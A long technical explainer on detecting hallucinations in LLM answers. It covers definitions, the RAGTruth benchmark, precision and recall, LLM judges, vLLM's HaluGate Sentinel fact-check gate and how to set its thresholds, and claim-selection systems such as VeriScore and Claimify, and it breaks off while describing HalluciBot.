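# Detecting hallucinations in LLM responses: fact-check classification and token-level detection

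## What a hallucination detector checks, and against what

Large language models (LLMs), the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, write fluent text whether or not they have a basis for it. A *hallucination* is a statement that lacks such a basis. A hallucination detector reads a model's answer and identifies these statements, ideally before anyone acts on them. Detection uses two kinds of classifier. A *fact-check classifier* decides whether a request or sentence needs checking, and a *token-level detector* marks the words in an answer that the evidence does not support. Both require someone to decide what counts as evidence.

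### True of the world, or supported by the source

Ji, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation*, give what they call the standard definition of hallucination: generated content that is "nonsensical or unfaithful to the provided source content". This works well for summaries, where the source is the article, but less well when a user asks a question without supplying a document. Researchers define hallucination differently in that case. Huang et al. (2023), in *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models*, also count errors about the real world, which they call "factuality hallucination" to distinguish them from "faithfulness hallucination". Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *HalluLens*, disagree and say a model hallucinates only when its output conflicts with its input or its training data. Under their definition, a model whose training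 data ends in September 2023 is out of date but not hallucinating if it names Tokyo as the host of the latest Summer Olympics.

The disagreement affects which answers count as hallucinations. In *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025) imagine a model that receives a passage placing Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street. Asked where Holmes lives, it replies that he is a fictional character with no real address. A summarization researcher might call the reply a hallucination because it contradicts the passage, while a researcher who works on general question answering might not, because the reply is true. They propose that every evaluation specify its reference for truth and which source takes precedence when two conflict.

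The detectors discussed here compare an answer with its *grounding context*, which is the documents, tool results or data that accompany the request. This context often comes from *retrieval-augmented generation* (RAG), in which software searches a collection of documents for relevant passages and puts them into the model's prompt. If the grounding context is factually wrong, the detector still judges the answer against it.

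Whether an answer is true and whether it matches its context are separate questions. *The Map of Misbelief* (2025) gives an example in which the context lists 2001 as the year Google was founded, and the model answers 1998. That answer is correct but contradicts the context. An answer of 2001 would have matched the context but been factually wrong. A detector that compares answers only with their context should flag 1998 and pass 2001.

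Testing whether an answer is supported by a given text is more practical than testing whether it is true, because testing truth takes a reliable source on every subject a user might raise. *RAGTruth* (Niu, Wu and colleagues, 2024), the most widely used test collection in this area, applies a strict standard of support. Six models wrote 17,790 answers from supplied web passages, news articles and records of local businesses, and paid annotators marked every unsupported span. About 43% of the answers contained at least one. The annotators also marked details that might well be true but that the material never mentions, such as a claim that a restaurant takes credit cards. Niu and colleagues reasoned that models often go wrong when they supply detailed facts from memory, partly because that memory is out of date.

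Some older evidence supports them. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (2020) found that over 90% of the hallucinations that added material missing from the source article were wrong. The summaries were single sentences written by the models of 2020. Additions by current models are probably right more often, so the figure is weak evidence today. Ji and colleagues also point out that a correct addition can make a text more informative. Niu and colleagues allowed for this by tagging possibly true additions separately, so that users who tolerate such additions can discount them.

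Whether a source supports an answer is also partly a matter of judgement. One passage in RAGTruth recommends 3D ultrasound scans between 20 and 32 weeks of pregnancy and adds that the best pictures come between 24 and 30. A model's answer said the best pictures come between 20 and 32 weeks, which the annotators marked as a conflict. Some models read an empty field in a business record as "no", and Niu and colleagues decided to count this as a hallucination. Two annotators working independently agreed on 91.8% of whole answers, but on only 78.8% at the span level.

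### The Eiffel Tower example

vLLM is an open-source project for running language models, and its Semantic Router is a *router*, software that chooses which of several models answers a request. In December 2025 the router's developers announced HaluGate, a detection pipeline that combines both kinds of classifier. vLLM's *Token-Level Truth*, the post that introduced it, contains an example worth keeping in mind throughout.

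A user asks, "When was the Eiffel Tower built?" The model calls a tool, in this case an outside look-up service for landmarks, which returns a short record giving the construction dates as 1887-1889, the height as 330 meters and the location as Paris, France. The model then replies that the tower was built in "1950", is "500 meters" tall and is in "Paris, France". The record is the grounding context, and it contradicts "1950" and "500 meters" but supports "Paris, France". A user who can see that the model consulted a tool has, if anything, more reason than usual to believe the answer.

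The request determines whether a response should be checked. The question about the tower asks for a verifiable fact, so a fact-check classifier should send it on for checking. "Write a poem about autumn" does not ask for one, and a detector run on the poem would flag invention that the user wanted. In HaluGate, the classifier reads only the prompt, before the model answers, so its decision cannot take into account that the model will write 1950. A classifier used this way, to switch a detector on or off, is called *the gate*.

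Deciding which words in the answer are unsupported requires the question, the record and the answer. A good token-level detector marks only "1950" and "500 meters".

Either decision can leave the answer unchecked. If the gate wrongly lets the question through, the detector never runs and the user reads 1950. If the gate correctly flags the question but the model called no tool, the detector has nothing to check the answer against. HaluGate then labels the response as unverified, which is accurate but doesn't show whether the date is right.

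*Beyond Document Grounding* (Kovács, He and colleagues, 2026) extends the same arrangement beyond prose to computer code, the output of developers' tools and structured documents. In one example, an otherwise correct expression calls a function named `set_active_device`, which does not exist. A verdict on the whole answer would leave a programmer to find the wrong name. The paper also treats the user's request as evidence, so behavior that nobody asked for is unsupported even if the code runs.

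### "Intrinsic" and "extrinsic"

Authors use the terms *intrinsic* and *extrinsic* hallucination in incompatible ways. Ji et al. call a hallucination intrinsic if it contradicts the source, as when a summary dates the approval of the first Ebola vaccine to 2021 but the article gives 2019. They call it extrinsic if the source neither supports nor contradicts it. Huang et al. describe the general categories in much the same way.

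Bang and colleagues use the same two terms but define them differently. Their intrinsic hallucinations include every mismatch with the input, whether the input contradicts the statement or merely fails to support it, and their extrinsic hallucinations are mismatches with the training data. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (Agnimo, Korba and colleagues, 2026) uses these definitions. *LettuceDetect* (Kovács and Recski, 2025) cites the survey by Ji and colleagues but gives nearly the reverse definitions. In that paper, intrinsic hallucinations arise from the model's own knowledge, and extrinsic ones occur when a response is not grounded in the supplied context. HaluGate's token-level detector takes its design from LettuceDetect, and vLLM uses the terms as LettuceDetect does.

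The wrong date for the Eiffel Tower is therefore an intrinsic hallucination under Ji's and Bang's definitions, and an extrinsic one under vLLM's. The HaluGate post lists "intrinsic hallucinations" among the things its pipeline cannot detect, meaning errors that a model makes from memory, with no tool result to compare them with. A reader who learned the term from Ji and colleagues would wrongly conclude that the pipeline misses contradictions of the source, which it is designed to catch.

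From here on, a statement is *contradicted* if it conflicts with the grounding context, and *unsupported* if the context does not back it up. Contradicted statements are therefore also unsupported. An *unsupported span* is a run of words in an answer that the context does not back up.

### From text to a flag

Language models handle text as *tokens*, which are words or fragments of words. The *generator*, the model that wrote the answer, produces them one after another. Most of the small detectors instead use an *encoder model*, which doesn't generate text. It reads the whole input at once and turns each token into a list of numbers that reflects the words on both sides of it. LettuceDetect and HaluGate both build on an encoder called ModernBERT, which can take in about 8,000 tokens. Kovács and Recski trained two versions of LettuceDetect, with 150 million and 396 million parameters (the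 adjustable numbers inside a model), both very small by LLM standards.

A *classification head*, a small final layer on top of the encoder, converts those numbers into a score. A model that produces one score for the whole text can serve as a fact-check classifier, while one that scores every token of the answer is a token-level detector. The *threshold* is the score above which the classifier flags a text or token. Kovács and Recski set it at 0.5 and HaluGate's default is 0.8, so a token that scores 0.7 would be flagged at the first threshold but not the second. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but misses more hallucinations.

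In *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection*, Liu, Xue and colleagues (2026) gave six models 2,675 RAGTruth answers and asked each model whether each answer contained anything unsupported. The models included gpt-6-sol, a general-purpose LLM from OpenAI, and Perplexity's pplx, a *decision model*, which assigns a probability to each verdict in a fixed list and picks one instead of writing text. The table below shows how people measure a detector's results, using counts calculated from the paper's published error rates and rounded to whole answers.

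| | gpt-6-sol flags | gpt-6-sol passes | pplx flags | pplx passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 943 hallucinated answers | 887 | 56 | 646 | 297 |
| 1,732 clean answers | 499 | 1,233 | 55 | 1,677 |

*Recall*, also called sensitivity, is the share of real hallucinations that the checker flags. It is 94% for gpt-6-sol (887 of 943) and 69% for pplx. *Precision* is the share of flags that are real hallucinations. It is 64% for gpt-6-sol (887 of 1,386) and 92% for pplx. *Specificity* is the share of clean answers left unflagged. It is 71% for gpt-6-sol and 97% for pplx.

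*F1* is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which stays close to the lower of the two. It is 0.76 for gpt-6-sol and 0.79 for pplx. A checker that flagged every answer would have perfect recall, a precision of 35% and an F1 of 0.52, so an F1 around 0.5 is not necessarily evidence of skill.

These two models both score 82.7% on the average of recall and specificity, a common summary measure, but they make different kinds of errors. One misses few hallucinations but raises a false alarm on more than a quarter of clean answers. The other rarely raises a false alarm but misses almost a third of the hallucinations.

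Precision also depends on how common hallucinations are among the answers checked. In this set, 35% of the answers contain a hallucination. If only 5% did, and gpt-6-sol kept the same recall and specificity, its precision would drop from 64% to about 15%.

All of these figures depend on the chosen threshold, but *AUROC* (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not. It is the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen hallucinated item above a randomly chosen clean one, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ordering scores 1. A detector with a high AUROC can still perform badly if its operator picks a poor threshold. The counts in the table also treat each answer as a single item, while a detector that marks words needs measures of how much its marked spans overlap with the actual hallucinated spans.

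### The usual alternative: a second large model as judge

In the table, gpt-6-sol is used as an *LLM-as-a-judge*. A developer gives a capable model the context and the answer, and prompts it to judge whether the context supports the answer. This method is popular because it requires no labeled examples or training, works on almost any material, and can produce a written explanation of each verdict.

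*HalluJudge* (Tantithamthavorn, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested such judges at the software company Atlassian, on comments that an LLM writes about proposed code changes. The judge reads the change and the comment, rates their mismatch from 0 to 4 and gives a reason. A typical hallucination is a comment that warns of an attack through database queries when the change touches none. The paper reports an F1 of 0.85 at an average cost of $0.009.

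The usual objections to using an LLM as a judge are cost and delay. According to vLLM, a GPT-4 judge takes 2 to 5 seconds and costs 1 to 3 cents per request, while HaluGate takes 76 to 162 milliseconds on an ordinary processor. Newer models have reduced the cost more than the delay. In the tests by Liu and colleagues, gpt-6-sol cost $10.97 for the 2,675 checks, or 0.4 cents each, and took 2.0 seconds per answer, even though they asked it only for a verdict with probabilities and no explanation. At that price, a service that checked a million answers of similar length a day would pay roughly $4,100 daily.

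The post also mentions that judges give different verdicts on the same input and favor text in their own style, both of which would matter here. Another complaint, that judges are biased toward answers in certain positions, matters mainly when a judge compares several answers side by side.

Decision models are also cheap, which weakens the cost argument for small encoders. Checking the same 2,675 answers with pplx cost 9 cents in total and took about a third of a second per answer. But in these tests pplx returned only one verdict per answer. In the Eiffel Tower example, that verdict would tell the user that something was wrong, but not whether it was the date, the height or the city. A generative judge can quote the error if the prompt asks for it, but the developer then pays for the extra text.

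## Classifying the prompt: does this request need fact-checking?

The gate in HaluGate is a small classifier called HaluGate Sentinel. It sees only the prompt, so it predicts whether the answer will need checking, and its score is the same whether that answer turns out right or wrong. The router's developers publish Sentinel on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, under the name LLM Semantic Router. Their model card, *HaluGate Sentinel*, is the main description of how the classifier works.

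### From prompt to decision

Sentinel uses the base version of the ModernBERT encoder. Its classification head works from a single list of numbers that stands for the whole prompt, and produces two scores, z₁ for the label "fact-check needed" and z₀ for "no fact-check needed". A standard function called softmax converts them into probabilities that add up to 1:

P(needed) = exp(z₁) / (exp(z₀) + exp(z₁))

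In the model card's examples, the classifier gives the Eiffel Tower question a probability of about 0.99 of needing fact-checking, and "Write a poem about spring" a probability of about 0.98 of not needing it.

The last step applies the threshold. In the developers' sample code, a request goes on to fact-checking if the probability of "needed" is at least 0.6. Otherwise the model answers without a fact-check. A prompt that scores 0.55 therefore skips the check, even though "needed" is the more likely label. The router stores the decision until the answer comes back, because the detector can't run before then. vLLM reports a median time of 12 milliseconds for this classification on an ordinary processor.

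ModernBERT-base had already learned from a large amount of general text, and the developers adapted it to this task with *LoRA* (low-rank adaptation). Most of an encoder's parameters sit in large square or rectangular grids of numbers, called matrices. LoRA leaves each original matrix W alone and learns a correction to add to it:

W′ = W + BA

If W has d rows and d columns, B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and d columns. The number r, called the *rank*, is 16 for Sentinel. With d = 768, W contains 589,824 numbers, while B and A together contain 24,576, about 4% as many. BA is the same size as W but can express only a limited range of changes, which is often enough to turn a general encoder into a classifier. Across the whole model, training changed 3.4 million of 149 million parameters.

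LoRA appeals to the router's developers because it lets several classifiers share one encoder. In the project's own paper, *vLLM Semantic Router*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) calculate that six classifiers would take up 575 megabytes this way instead of 3,438. Sharing the encoder doesn't reduce computation, since each classifier still needs its own pass through it.

### What the training labels measure

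The developers trained Sentinel on 50,000 prompts, half labeled as needing fact-checking and half as not needing it. The first half comes from question-answering datasets such as SQuAD, TriviaQA and HotpotQA, from information-seeking conversations, and from datasets built to study hallucination, such as HaluEval and TruthfulQA. The second half comes from WritingPrompts (story ideas), Dolly (creative writing, summarization and brainstorming) and Alpaca (coding, math, opinion and general instructions). The NISQ dataset contributes to both halves because it separates information-seeking questions from other questions. vLLM's announcement gives a slightly different list, which omits NISQ and adds, among others, a set of code descriptions, so the exact mix of training data is uncertain.

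Nearly all of these prompts are labeled according to the collection they came from, so a TriviaQA question is labeled as needing a fact-check. This is an easy way to get 50,000 labels, but the classifier could get most of them right from style alone, without learning which requests lead to factual claims. Quiz questions tend to be short, begin with "who" or "when" and end in a question mark, while creative and coding prompts are more often instructions.

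It would then fail on requests whose style and content don't match. "Describe the structure of an atom" is a general instruction, which the card assigns to the "not needed" half, but every sentence of a good answer is a factual claim. "Who would win a fight between a wizard and a vampire?" looks like a quiz question but has no factual answer. NISQ is the exception because knowing that a prompt comes from it doesn't reveal the prompt's label, so Sentinel's accuracy on the NISQ prompts alone would probably be more informative than its accuracy on all prompts.

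A second problem would remain even if Sentinel learned the labels for the right reasons. The developers describe their target as "does this prompt require world knowledge / external facts?", but whether HaluGate's detector is needed depends on whether the response might contain something that the grounding context doesn't support. A request to summarize a supplied article requires little outside knowledge, yet the summary can easily misstate the article. News summaries are one of the three kinds of answer in RAGTruth, but the card puts Dolly's summarization prompts in the "not needed" half. It does the same with coding, where Kovács and colleagues found errors such as a call to a function that doesn't exist.

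For summaries and code, a gate that perfectly reproduced its training labels would switch the detector off in cases where the detector has a text to check against. Accuracy measured on those labels can't reveal this problem, because the gate's decisions match the labels.

### The 96.4% figure

The developers report that Sentinel classified 96.4% of its validation prompts correctly, with an F1 of 0.965. These prompts were held back from training but appear to come from the same collections as the training prompts. If so, these results mainly measure how well Sentinel distinguishes one group of collections from another, and a classifier that had learned only the collections' styles would also score well.

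The card also reports a perfect score on 27 borderline prompts that the developers chose. Even if these were a random sample of borderline prompts, that score would be compatible with a true error rate of up to about 10%, at 95% confidence.

vLLM Semantic Router's own guide to fact-check routing gives a lower accuracy of 80-90%. It lists error rates of 5-10% for creative prompts marked as factual and 5-10% for factual prompts marked as creative. These rates are consistent with the stated accuracy if they are shares of all prompts. In that case, the gate would miss 10-20% of factual prompts when half of the traffic is factual. At 96.4% accuracy on a balanced set, it would miss at most 7.2% of them.

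The router's domain classifier, a sibling of Sentinel that sorts prompts into 14 subjects such as law and physics, provides some evidence of how such scores change on unfamiliar prompts. According to a vLLM Semantic Router bug report (2026), the project had measured the classifier's accuracy at about 82% using the same exam questions it was trained on. On 14,042 unseen exam questions, its accuracy was 78.2%. The drop was larger when the wording changed. In a separate test of 994 mostly hand-written prompts, the classifier got 74.5% right when they read like a textbook and 60.0% when they read like something a user would type.

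The domain classifier performs a different task and was trained more recently, so these numbers don't transfer to Sentinel. But the "needed" half of Sentinel's data also comes largely from research question collections, so Sentinel could plausibly show a similar drop on casual wording.

All the available accuracy figures for Sentinel come from the project itself. Liu, Chen and colleagues measured Sentinel's speed but not its accuracy, and wrote in June 2026 that they were preparing accuracy tests of HaluGate on HaluEval and another benchmark. Sentinel's training data includes HaluEval, so testing the full pipeline on it would overstate Sentinel's accuracy. A vLLM Semantic Router research plan from July 2026 still lists baseline measurements for the fact-check classifier and tests on unfamiliar kinds of prompt as future work.

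One easy and useful test would be to reword each prompt to change its style but keep its content. For example, "When was the Eiffel Tower built?" becomes "Write a sentence giving the construction dates of the Eiffel Tower", and "Write a poem about autumn" becomes "Could you make up a poem about autumn?" If Sentinel has learned which requests call for facts, its labels should mostly stay the same.

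Research on *check-worthiness*, or which claims are worth a fact-checker's time, offers a precedent. *MultiCW* (Hyben, Kula and colleagues) provides 123,722 samples in 16 languages, split evenly between formal and informal writing and balanced between claims that are and aren't worth checking. The samples are claims rather than requests to a chatbot, so they can't be used to test Sentinel directly, but a set of prompts with the same balance could be.

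A more expensive test would measure whether the gate lets errors through, which is what an operator cares about. It would use a random sample of real requests that came with a grounding context, since the detector can't run without one. Human annotators would label each request and, like the RAGTruth annotators, mark unsupported spans in the response. The gate's recall would be the share of responses with a checkable error that it would have sent to the detector.

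The sample has to include requests that the gate skipped. The router's documentation advises operators to log and track misclassified prompts, but somebody has to read the answers to find out which decisions were wrong. If annotators read 1,000 skipped responses and find errors in 20, the error rate among skipped responses is about 2%, and probably between 1% and 3%. A service that skips 500,000 responses a day would then have about 10,000 unchecked errors daily.

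### Setting the threshold

The best threshold depends on what a wasted check and a missed error each cost. Let p be the probability that a request needs a check, in the strict sense that the answer will contain an error which the check would catch. Skipping the check has an expected cost of p times the cost of a missed error. Running it has the cost of a check. So the operator should check when

p × (cost of a missed error) > (cost of a check)

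or, rearranged, when p is greater than the cost of a check divided by the cost of a missed error. If a missed error costs 20 times as much as a check, the threshold on p should be 0.05.

Sentinel's score estimates the probability that a prompt belongs to the factual class, not p. Most answers to factual prompts contain no error, and the detector misses some of the errors that do occur, so a score of 0.6 corresponds to a lower chance that a check will catch an error. If the score were p, a threshold of 0.6 would look far too high. It would be correct only if running a check were 60% as bad as missing an error, which is hard to believe when the check takes a fraction of a second on an ordinary processor.

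Suppose, for illustration, that 10% of the answers to factual prompts contain an unsupported span, that the detector catches half of those, and that other prompts produce no errors. A score of s then corresponds to p = 0.05 × s, and the right thresholds are much higher:

| Cost of a missed error, as a multiple of the cost of a check | Threshold on p | Threshold on Sentinel's score |
|---|---|---|
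| 20 | 0.05 | 1.0 (never worth checking) |
| 33 | 0.03 | 0.6 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.2 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.02 |

Under these assumptions, the default of 0.6 suits a service where missing an error is about 33 times as bad as running a check. That could be reasonable for casual use, but not for medical questions, where a wrong dose might be many thousands of times as bad as running a check.

Checking a response takes compute and can also raise false alarms. If the detector wrongly flags a line in a poem, the user sees a pointless warning, or never sees the poem if the operator has set the router to block flagged answers. These false alarms are probably the best reason to set a fairly high threshold, and they matter more when the response to a flag is more drastic.

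The calculation also assumes that Sentinel's scores are *calibrated*, meaning that about 60% of the prompts that score 0.6 are factual. The developers haven't published evidence on this. Even if the scores were calibrated on the training data, they would be off in most deployments, because half of the training prompts were factual and real traffic has a different mix. An operator can correct for this with Bayes' rule by converting the score to odds and multiplying them by the ratio of factual to other prompts in the service's own traffic. A score of 0.6 means odds of 1.5 to 1. For a coding assistant where 10% of prompts are factual, the odds fall to 1.5 × (10/90), or about 0.17, which is a probability of 14%. For a service where 65% are factual, the share that vLLM assumes for production workloads, the same score corresponds to 74%.

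In the card, the developers sensibly recommend treating the score as a soft signal, checking by default when a prompt is ambiguous, and choosing thresholds that send more traffic to fact-checking in finance, healthcare and law. But lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.2 in their sample code would not change any decisions, because the code requires "needed" to be the more likely label as well as to reach the threshold, and the more likely of two labels always has a probability of at least 0.5. To benefit from a lower threshold, an operator has to remove the first condition and compare P(needed) with the threshold directly.

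The routing guide recommends joining the gate to the domain classifier with "and", so that a rule applies only if the prompt is, say, both scientific and factual. The guide presents this as a way to improve accuracy, and it should reduce wasted checks, but it also misses more prompts. If the gate catches 90% of the prompts that should match, the domain classifier catches 80%, and their errors are independent, the combined rule catches 72%. vLLM Semantic Router's *Hallucination Detection*, another part of the documentation, gives an example that joins the two signals with "or". Under the same assumptions, that rule would catch 98% of the prompts that both signals should catch, though it would also apply to many more prompts overall.

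vLLM Semantic Router's *Fact Check Signal* now also suggests using the same label to help choose a stronger model for prompts where evidence matters. A misclassified prompt could then miss both the fact-check and the stronger model.

### Stated limits and the newer version

The developers state three limits in the card. They trained Sentinel only on English and don't consider it reliable in other languages. Philosophical or mixed questions, such as "Is time travel possible?", may get uncertain scores. They also didn't specifically train it on highly specialized fields, such as niche areas of science. This last limit is awkward given their advice on thresholds, because missed errors are often most harmful in specialist medical or legal questions.

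Long prompts are another weak point, at least in the sample code, which cuts off everything after the first 512 tokens. If a user pastes in a long article and puts a question at the end, Sentinel classifies the prompt using only the start of the article, without the question. This matters because requests with a lot of pasted material are the ones that come with a grounding context to check the response against.

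A newer version handles more languages and longer prompts. For version 0.2 of the router, called Athena, vLLM rebuilt its classifiers, including the fact-check classifier, on mmBERT, a multilingual encoder related to ModernBERT. mmBERT has 307 million parameters, covers more than 1,800 languages and can read about 32,000 tokens. By July 2026 this fact-check classifier was the router's default, according to a vLLM Semantic Router planning issue (2026). The default is a *merged* model, meaning the developers have permanently added the LoRA correction to the encoder's matrices. Each classifier therefore has its own full copy of the encoder, so the memory saving that motivated LoRA is lost for now. The planning issue proposes testing whether to bring it back.

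The Athena announcement reports many speed measurements but no accuracy figures for the new fact-check classifier. A multilingual encoder helps the classifier handle other languages, but doesn't guarantee that it separates factual from creative prompts as well in Hindi or Polish as in English. vLLM Semantic Router's documentation page *What is MoM Model Family?* still lists Sentinel as a model built on BERT, an older encoder, and gives its purpose as "hallucination screening", which could mislead readers into thinking it examines answers.

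The larger encoder is also slower. Liu, Chen and colleagues measured one of the new classifiers on an ordinary CPU, where it took 120 milliseconds for a 512-token prompt and 9.7 seconds for an 8,192-token prompt. Those 9.7 seconds are longer than gpt-6-sol took, on average, to judge a whole RAGTruth answer. On a data-center GPU, the times were 6 and 237 milliseconds, so the new gate is fast for long prompts only if the operator has such hardware.

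Athena avoids the delay by shortening long prompts before the classifiers read them. It scores sentences with simple word statistics and can reduce 16,000 tokens to 512. By default, the classifiers that look for attacks and personal data still get the full text, but vLLM doesn't list the fact-check classifier as an exception. In the bug report on the domain classifier, shortened prompts kept the same subject label only 68.2% of the time.

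## Choosing what to check by sentence or by predicted risk

A prompt classifier makes one decision for the whole answer before it is generated. This works when a request calls for only facts or only invention, but the reply to "Tell me about the Eiffel Tower" could easily contain a greeting, several facts and some praise for the view. One alternative is to wait for the answer and decide which sentences need checking. Another is to predict how likely the generator is to make a mistake and do more checking where the risk is high.

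### Check-worthy claims and verifiable claims

Sentence-level selection comes from political journalism. *Toward Automated Fact-Checking* (Hassan, Arslan and colleagues, 2017) describes ClaimBuster, a system that scores the sentences of a political debate so that fact-checkers know where to start. Hassan and colleagues estimate that researching and writing an article about one claim takes about a day, so fact-checkers cannot check most claims.

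ClaimBuster distinguishes three kinds of sentence. "But I think it's time to talk about the future" is non-factual. "Two days ago we ate lunch at a restaurant" is factual but unimportant, because the public wouldn't care whether it is true. "He voted against the first Gulf War" is *check-worthy*. A claim is *verifiable* if evidence could settle it, and check-worthy if it also matters enough to be worth the effort. ClaimBuster scores each sentence by its estimated probability of being check-worthy.

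People disagree a lot about which sentences are worth checking. In *A Context-Aware Approach for Detecting Check-Worthy Claims in Political Debates*, Gencheva, Koychev and colleagues (2019) collected the choices of nine news and fact-checking organizations in four US debates from 2016. Of 5,415 sentences, at least one organization checked 880, at least two checked 388, and all nine checked only one. The organizations followed their own editorial lines and weren't trying to be exhaustive, so these numbers probably overstate the disagreement. Gencheva and colleagues also trained a model to rank the sentences, using context such as the opponent's reply and the audience's applause. At least one organization had checked 60% of the model's top 50 sentences, compared with about 40% for ClaimBuster and 16% for a random ranking.

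Many teams worked on the same problem in the CheckThat! shared tasks, a series of research competitions that began in 2018 and later expanded to tweets and more languages.

Ranking claims by importance makes sense when a check takes a day, but much less when a detector takes a fraction of a second. It could also do harm by leaving out errors that users want caught, such as a wrong date in an answer about a monument. Most systems that check LLM output therefore select claims only by whether they are verifiable. In *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, Metropolitansky and Larson (2025) explicitly avoid check-worthiness because they consider it subjective.

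### Selecting claims in an LLM's answer

Many of these systems split an answer into short claims, search for evidence on each one and then judge it. SAFE (2024) also drops claims that are irrelevant to the user's question. *VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) reports that SAFE's developers justified this step with an answer about the Eiffel Tower that mentions that the Nile is in Egypt. Relevance is a strange criterion for catching hallucinations, since an irrelevant claim can still be false. The step also seems to work badly. When Song and colleagues ran SAFE on five texts, it removed 11% of 211 claims (about 23), and they judged 58% of the removed claims to be relevant. With so few removed claims, this error rate is very rough.

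Song and colleagues' system, VeriScore, keeps a claim only if it describes an event or state in the real world, with the details needed to identify it. It ignores advice, fiction and subjective opinion. On stories that GPT-4 wrote from creative prompts, it found 0.03 claims per sentence, compared with 2.31 on GPT-4's continuations of recent non-fiction books. VeriScore can distinguish these two kinds of text because it analyzes the answer instead of predicting from the prompt what the answer will contain.

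Three human raters compared VeriScore's claims with SAFE's on 120 texts and preferred VeriScore's in 334 of 360 judgements. The setup somewhat favored VeriScore, because the raters had to pick the list with more verifiable and less unverifiable content, which is what VeriScore aims for, and because Song and colleagues ran SAFE without its relevance step to save time and money.

Metropolitansky and Larson's Claimify system has a separate selection stage. An LLM reads the user's question, the sentence and up to five sentences on either side, then rejects the sentence, keeps it, or rewrites it without the unverifiable part. For example, given a sentence about a neutron star that spins at "mind blowing speeds" of up to 600 rotations per second, it removes "mind blowing" and keeps the number. Claimify generates three outputs for each sentence and keeps the sentence if at least two of them include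 verifiable content. A later stage discards sentences that are too ambiguous to interpret, even if they are partly clear.

The test of Claimify and other systems used 396 answers from Microsoft Copilot. Human annotators first labeled whether each sentence contained a verifiable claim, and 63% of the sentences did. Agreement between annotators was 0.72 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. It had been 0.44 in the first practice round, before they discussed their disagreements, so it isn't obvious which sentences are verifiable. On the 82% of sentences where both annotators felt confident, agreement was 0.86.

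In the table below, a sentence counts as "kept" if a system found at least one claim in it. AFaCTA classifies sentences by a vote over several prompts and does not extract claims.

| System | Recall: claim sentences kept | Specificity: other sentences skipped | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claimify | 93.9% | 88.3% | 91.8% |
| AFaCTA | 94.5% | 59.8% | 81.6% |
| VeriScore | 67.8% | 97.9% | 79.0% |
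| SAFE | 99.5% | 6.5% | 65.0% |
| Keeping every sentence | 100% | 0% | 63% |

SAFE does barely better than keeping every sentence, which is unsurprising because its prompts don't mention sentences without claims, and Metropolitansky and Larson appear to have left out its relevance step. Claimify's lead is probably somewhat inflated, because the annotators' guidelines use Claimify's idea of a verifiable claim, and one of the paper's two authors was an annotator and settled the disagreements.

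Recall matters more than specificity here, because a missed error usually does far more harm than a needless check. The Copilot answers averaged 16 sentences, about ten of which contained a verifiable claim. VeriScore would skip about three of those ten, and Claimify fewer than one. A method can also keep a sentence but miss some of the claims in it. When Metropolitansky and Larson broke the sentences into separate pieces of information, Claimify covered 87.6% of the verifiable pieces and VeriScore 56.1%.

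Google Cloud sells a service that selects which sentences to check. According to its documentation, *Check grounding with RAG*, the service takes an answer and up to 200 reference texts and returns a support score between 0 and 1. It treats each sentence as one claim, returns a true-or-false field called "grounding check required" for each, and doesn't check sentences where the field is false. In the documentation's example, the field is false for "Here is what I found." and true for "Titanic was directed by James Cameron." A call takes less than half a second.

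The field lets a developer distinguish a sentence that passed the check from one that was never checked. But the documentation doesn't define which sentences require a check or give the accuracy of that decision. The overall score roughly measures the share of claims that the references support, and in the example it stays at 0.99 even though the response includes the unchecked sentence. The score would presumably also stay high if the service wrongly skipped a false sentence.

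### One paragraph under five criteria

Suppose a model answers a question about the Eiffel Tower like this: "Hello, and thanks for asking! The Eiffel Tower was completed in 1950. It is the most beautiful structure in Paris. Its usefulness as a radio antenna may have saved it from demolition." Applying each system's published definitions and examples by hand gives roughly these results:

| Sentence | ClaimBuster | SAFE's relevance step | VeriScore | Claimify | Google |
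|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greeting | skip | skip | skip | skip | skip |
| Date | probably skip | keep | keep | keep | keep |
| Opinion | skip | keep | skip | skip | unclear |
| Hedged causal claim | unclear | keep | unclear | keep part | probably keep |

The date is the only clear error, and ClaimBuster might well skip it as unimportant. All the systems designed for LLM output should select it for checking.

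It is harder to decide whether to check the hedged claim. Claimify's guidelines classify speculation as unverifiable, and in one of the paper's examples it rejects a sentence because of the word "could". Here it would probably keep "the tower was useful as a radio antenna" and drop the claim that this use saved the tower. But a hedged claim can still do harm. A patient who reads that a drug "may cause liver damage" could stop taking it, even if the supplied leaflet doesn't mention liver damage.

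Advice is a bigger problem. VeriScore and Claimify select only sentences that evidence about the world could settle, so they skip recommendations, which aren't true or false. But if a leaflet says to take one tablet a day and the model's summary reads "Take two tablets a day", the summary dangerously contradicts its grounding context. A detector with a grounding context needs to check any sentence that could misstate that context, including instructions, reported opinions and hedged claims. A developer who puts a claim selector in front of such a detector should probably change the selector's definition of a claim and test it on instructions in particular.

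### Predicting risk from the question

A selector finds claims, but most claims in a typical answer are correct. Ideally, an operator would know which ones are likely to be wrong. *Is There No Such Thing as a Bad Question?* (Watson, Cho and Srishankar, 2025) presents HalluciBot, which tries to predict errors from the question alone. To set a threshold, an operator needs the chance of an error, and HalluciBot's target is closer to that than HaluGate Sentinel's.

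To get training labels, Watson and colleagues took 369,837 questions from 13 datasets. For each one, they had GPT-3.5 write five rewordings with the same meaning, then had it answer all six versions once each, which gave about 2.2 million answers. They compared each answer with the known correct one by approximate text matching. The estimated risk of a question is

risk = (number of wrong answers) / 6

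They labeled a question as risky if at least one of the six answers was wrong, and trained RoBERTa, an encoder model, to predict the label. The encoder also gets a tag indicating whether the question comes with a passage, with multiple-choice options or with neither. In use, HalluciBot needs one pass through this encoder and no LLM.

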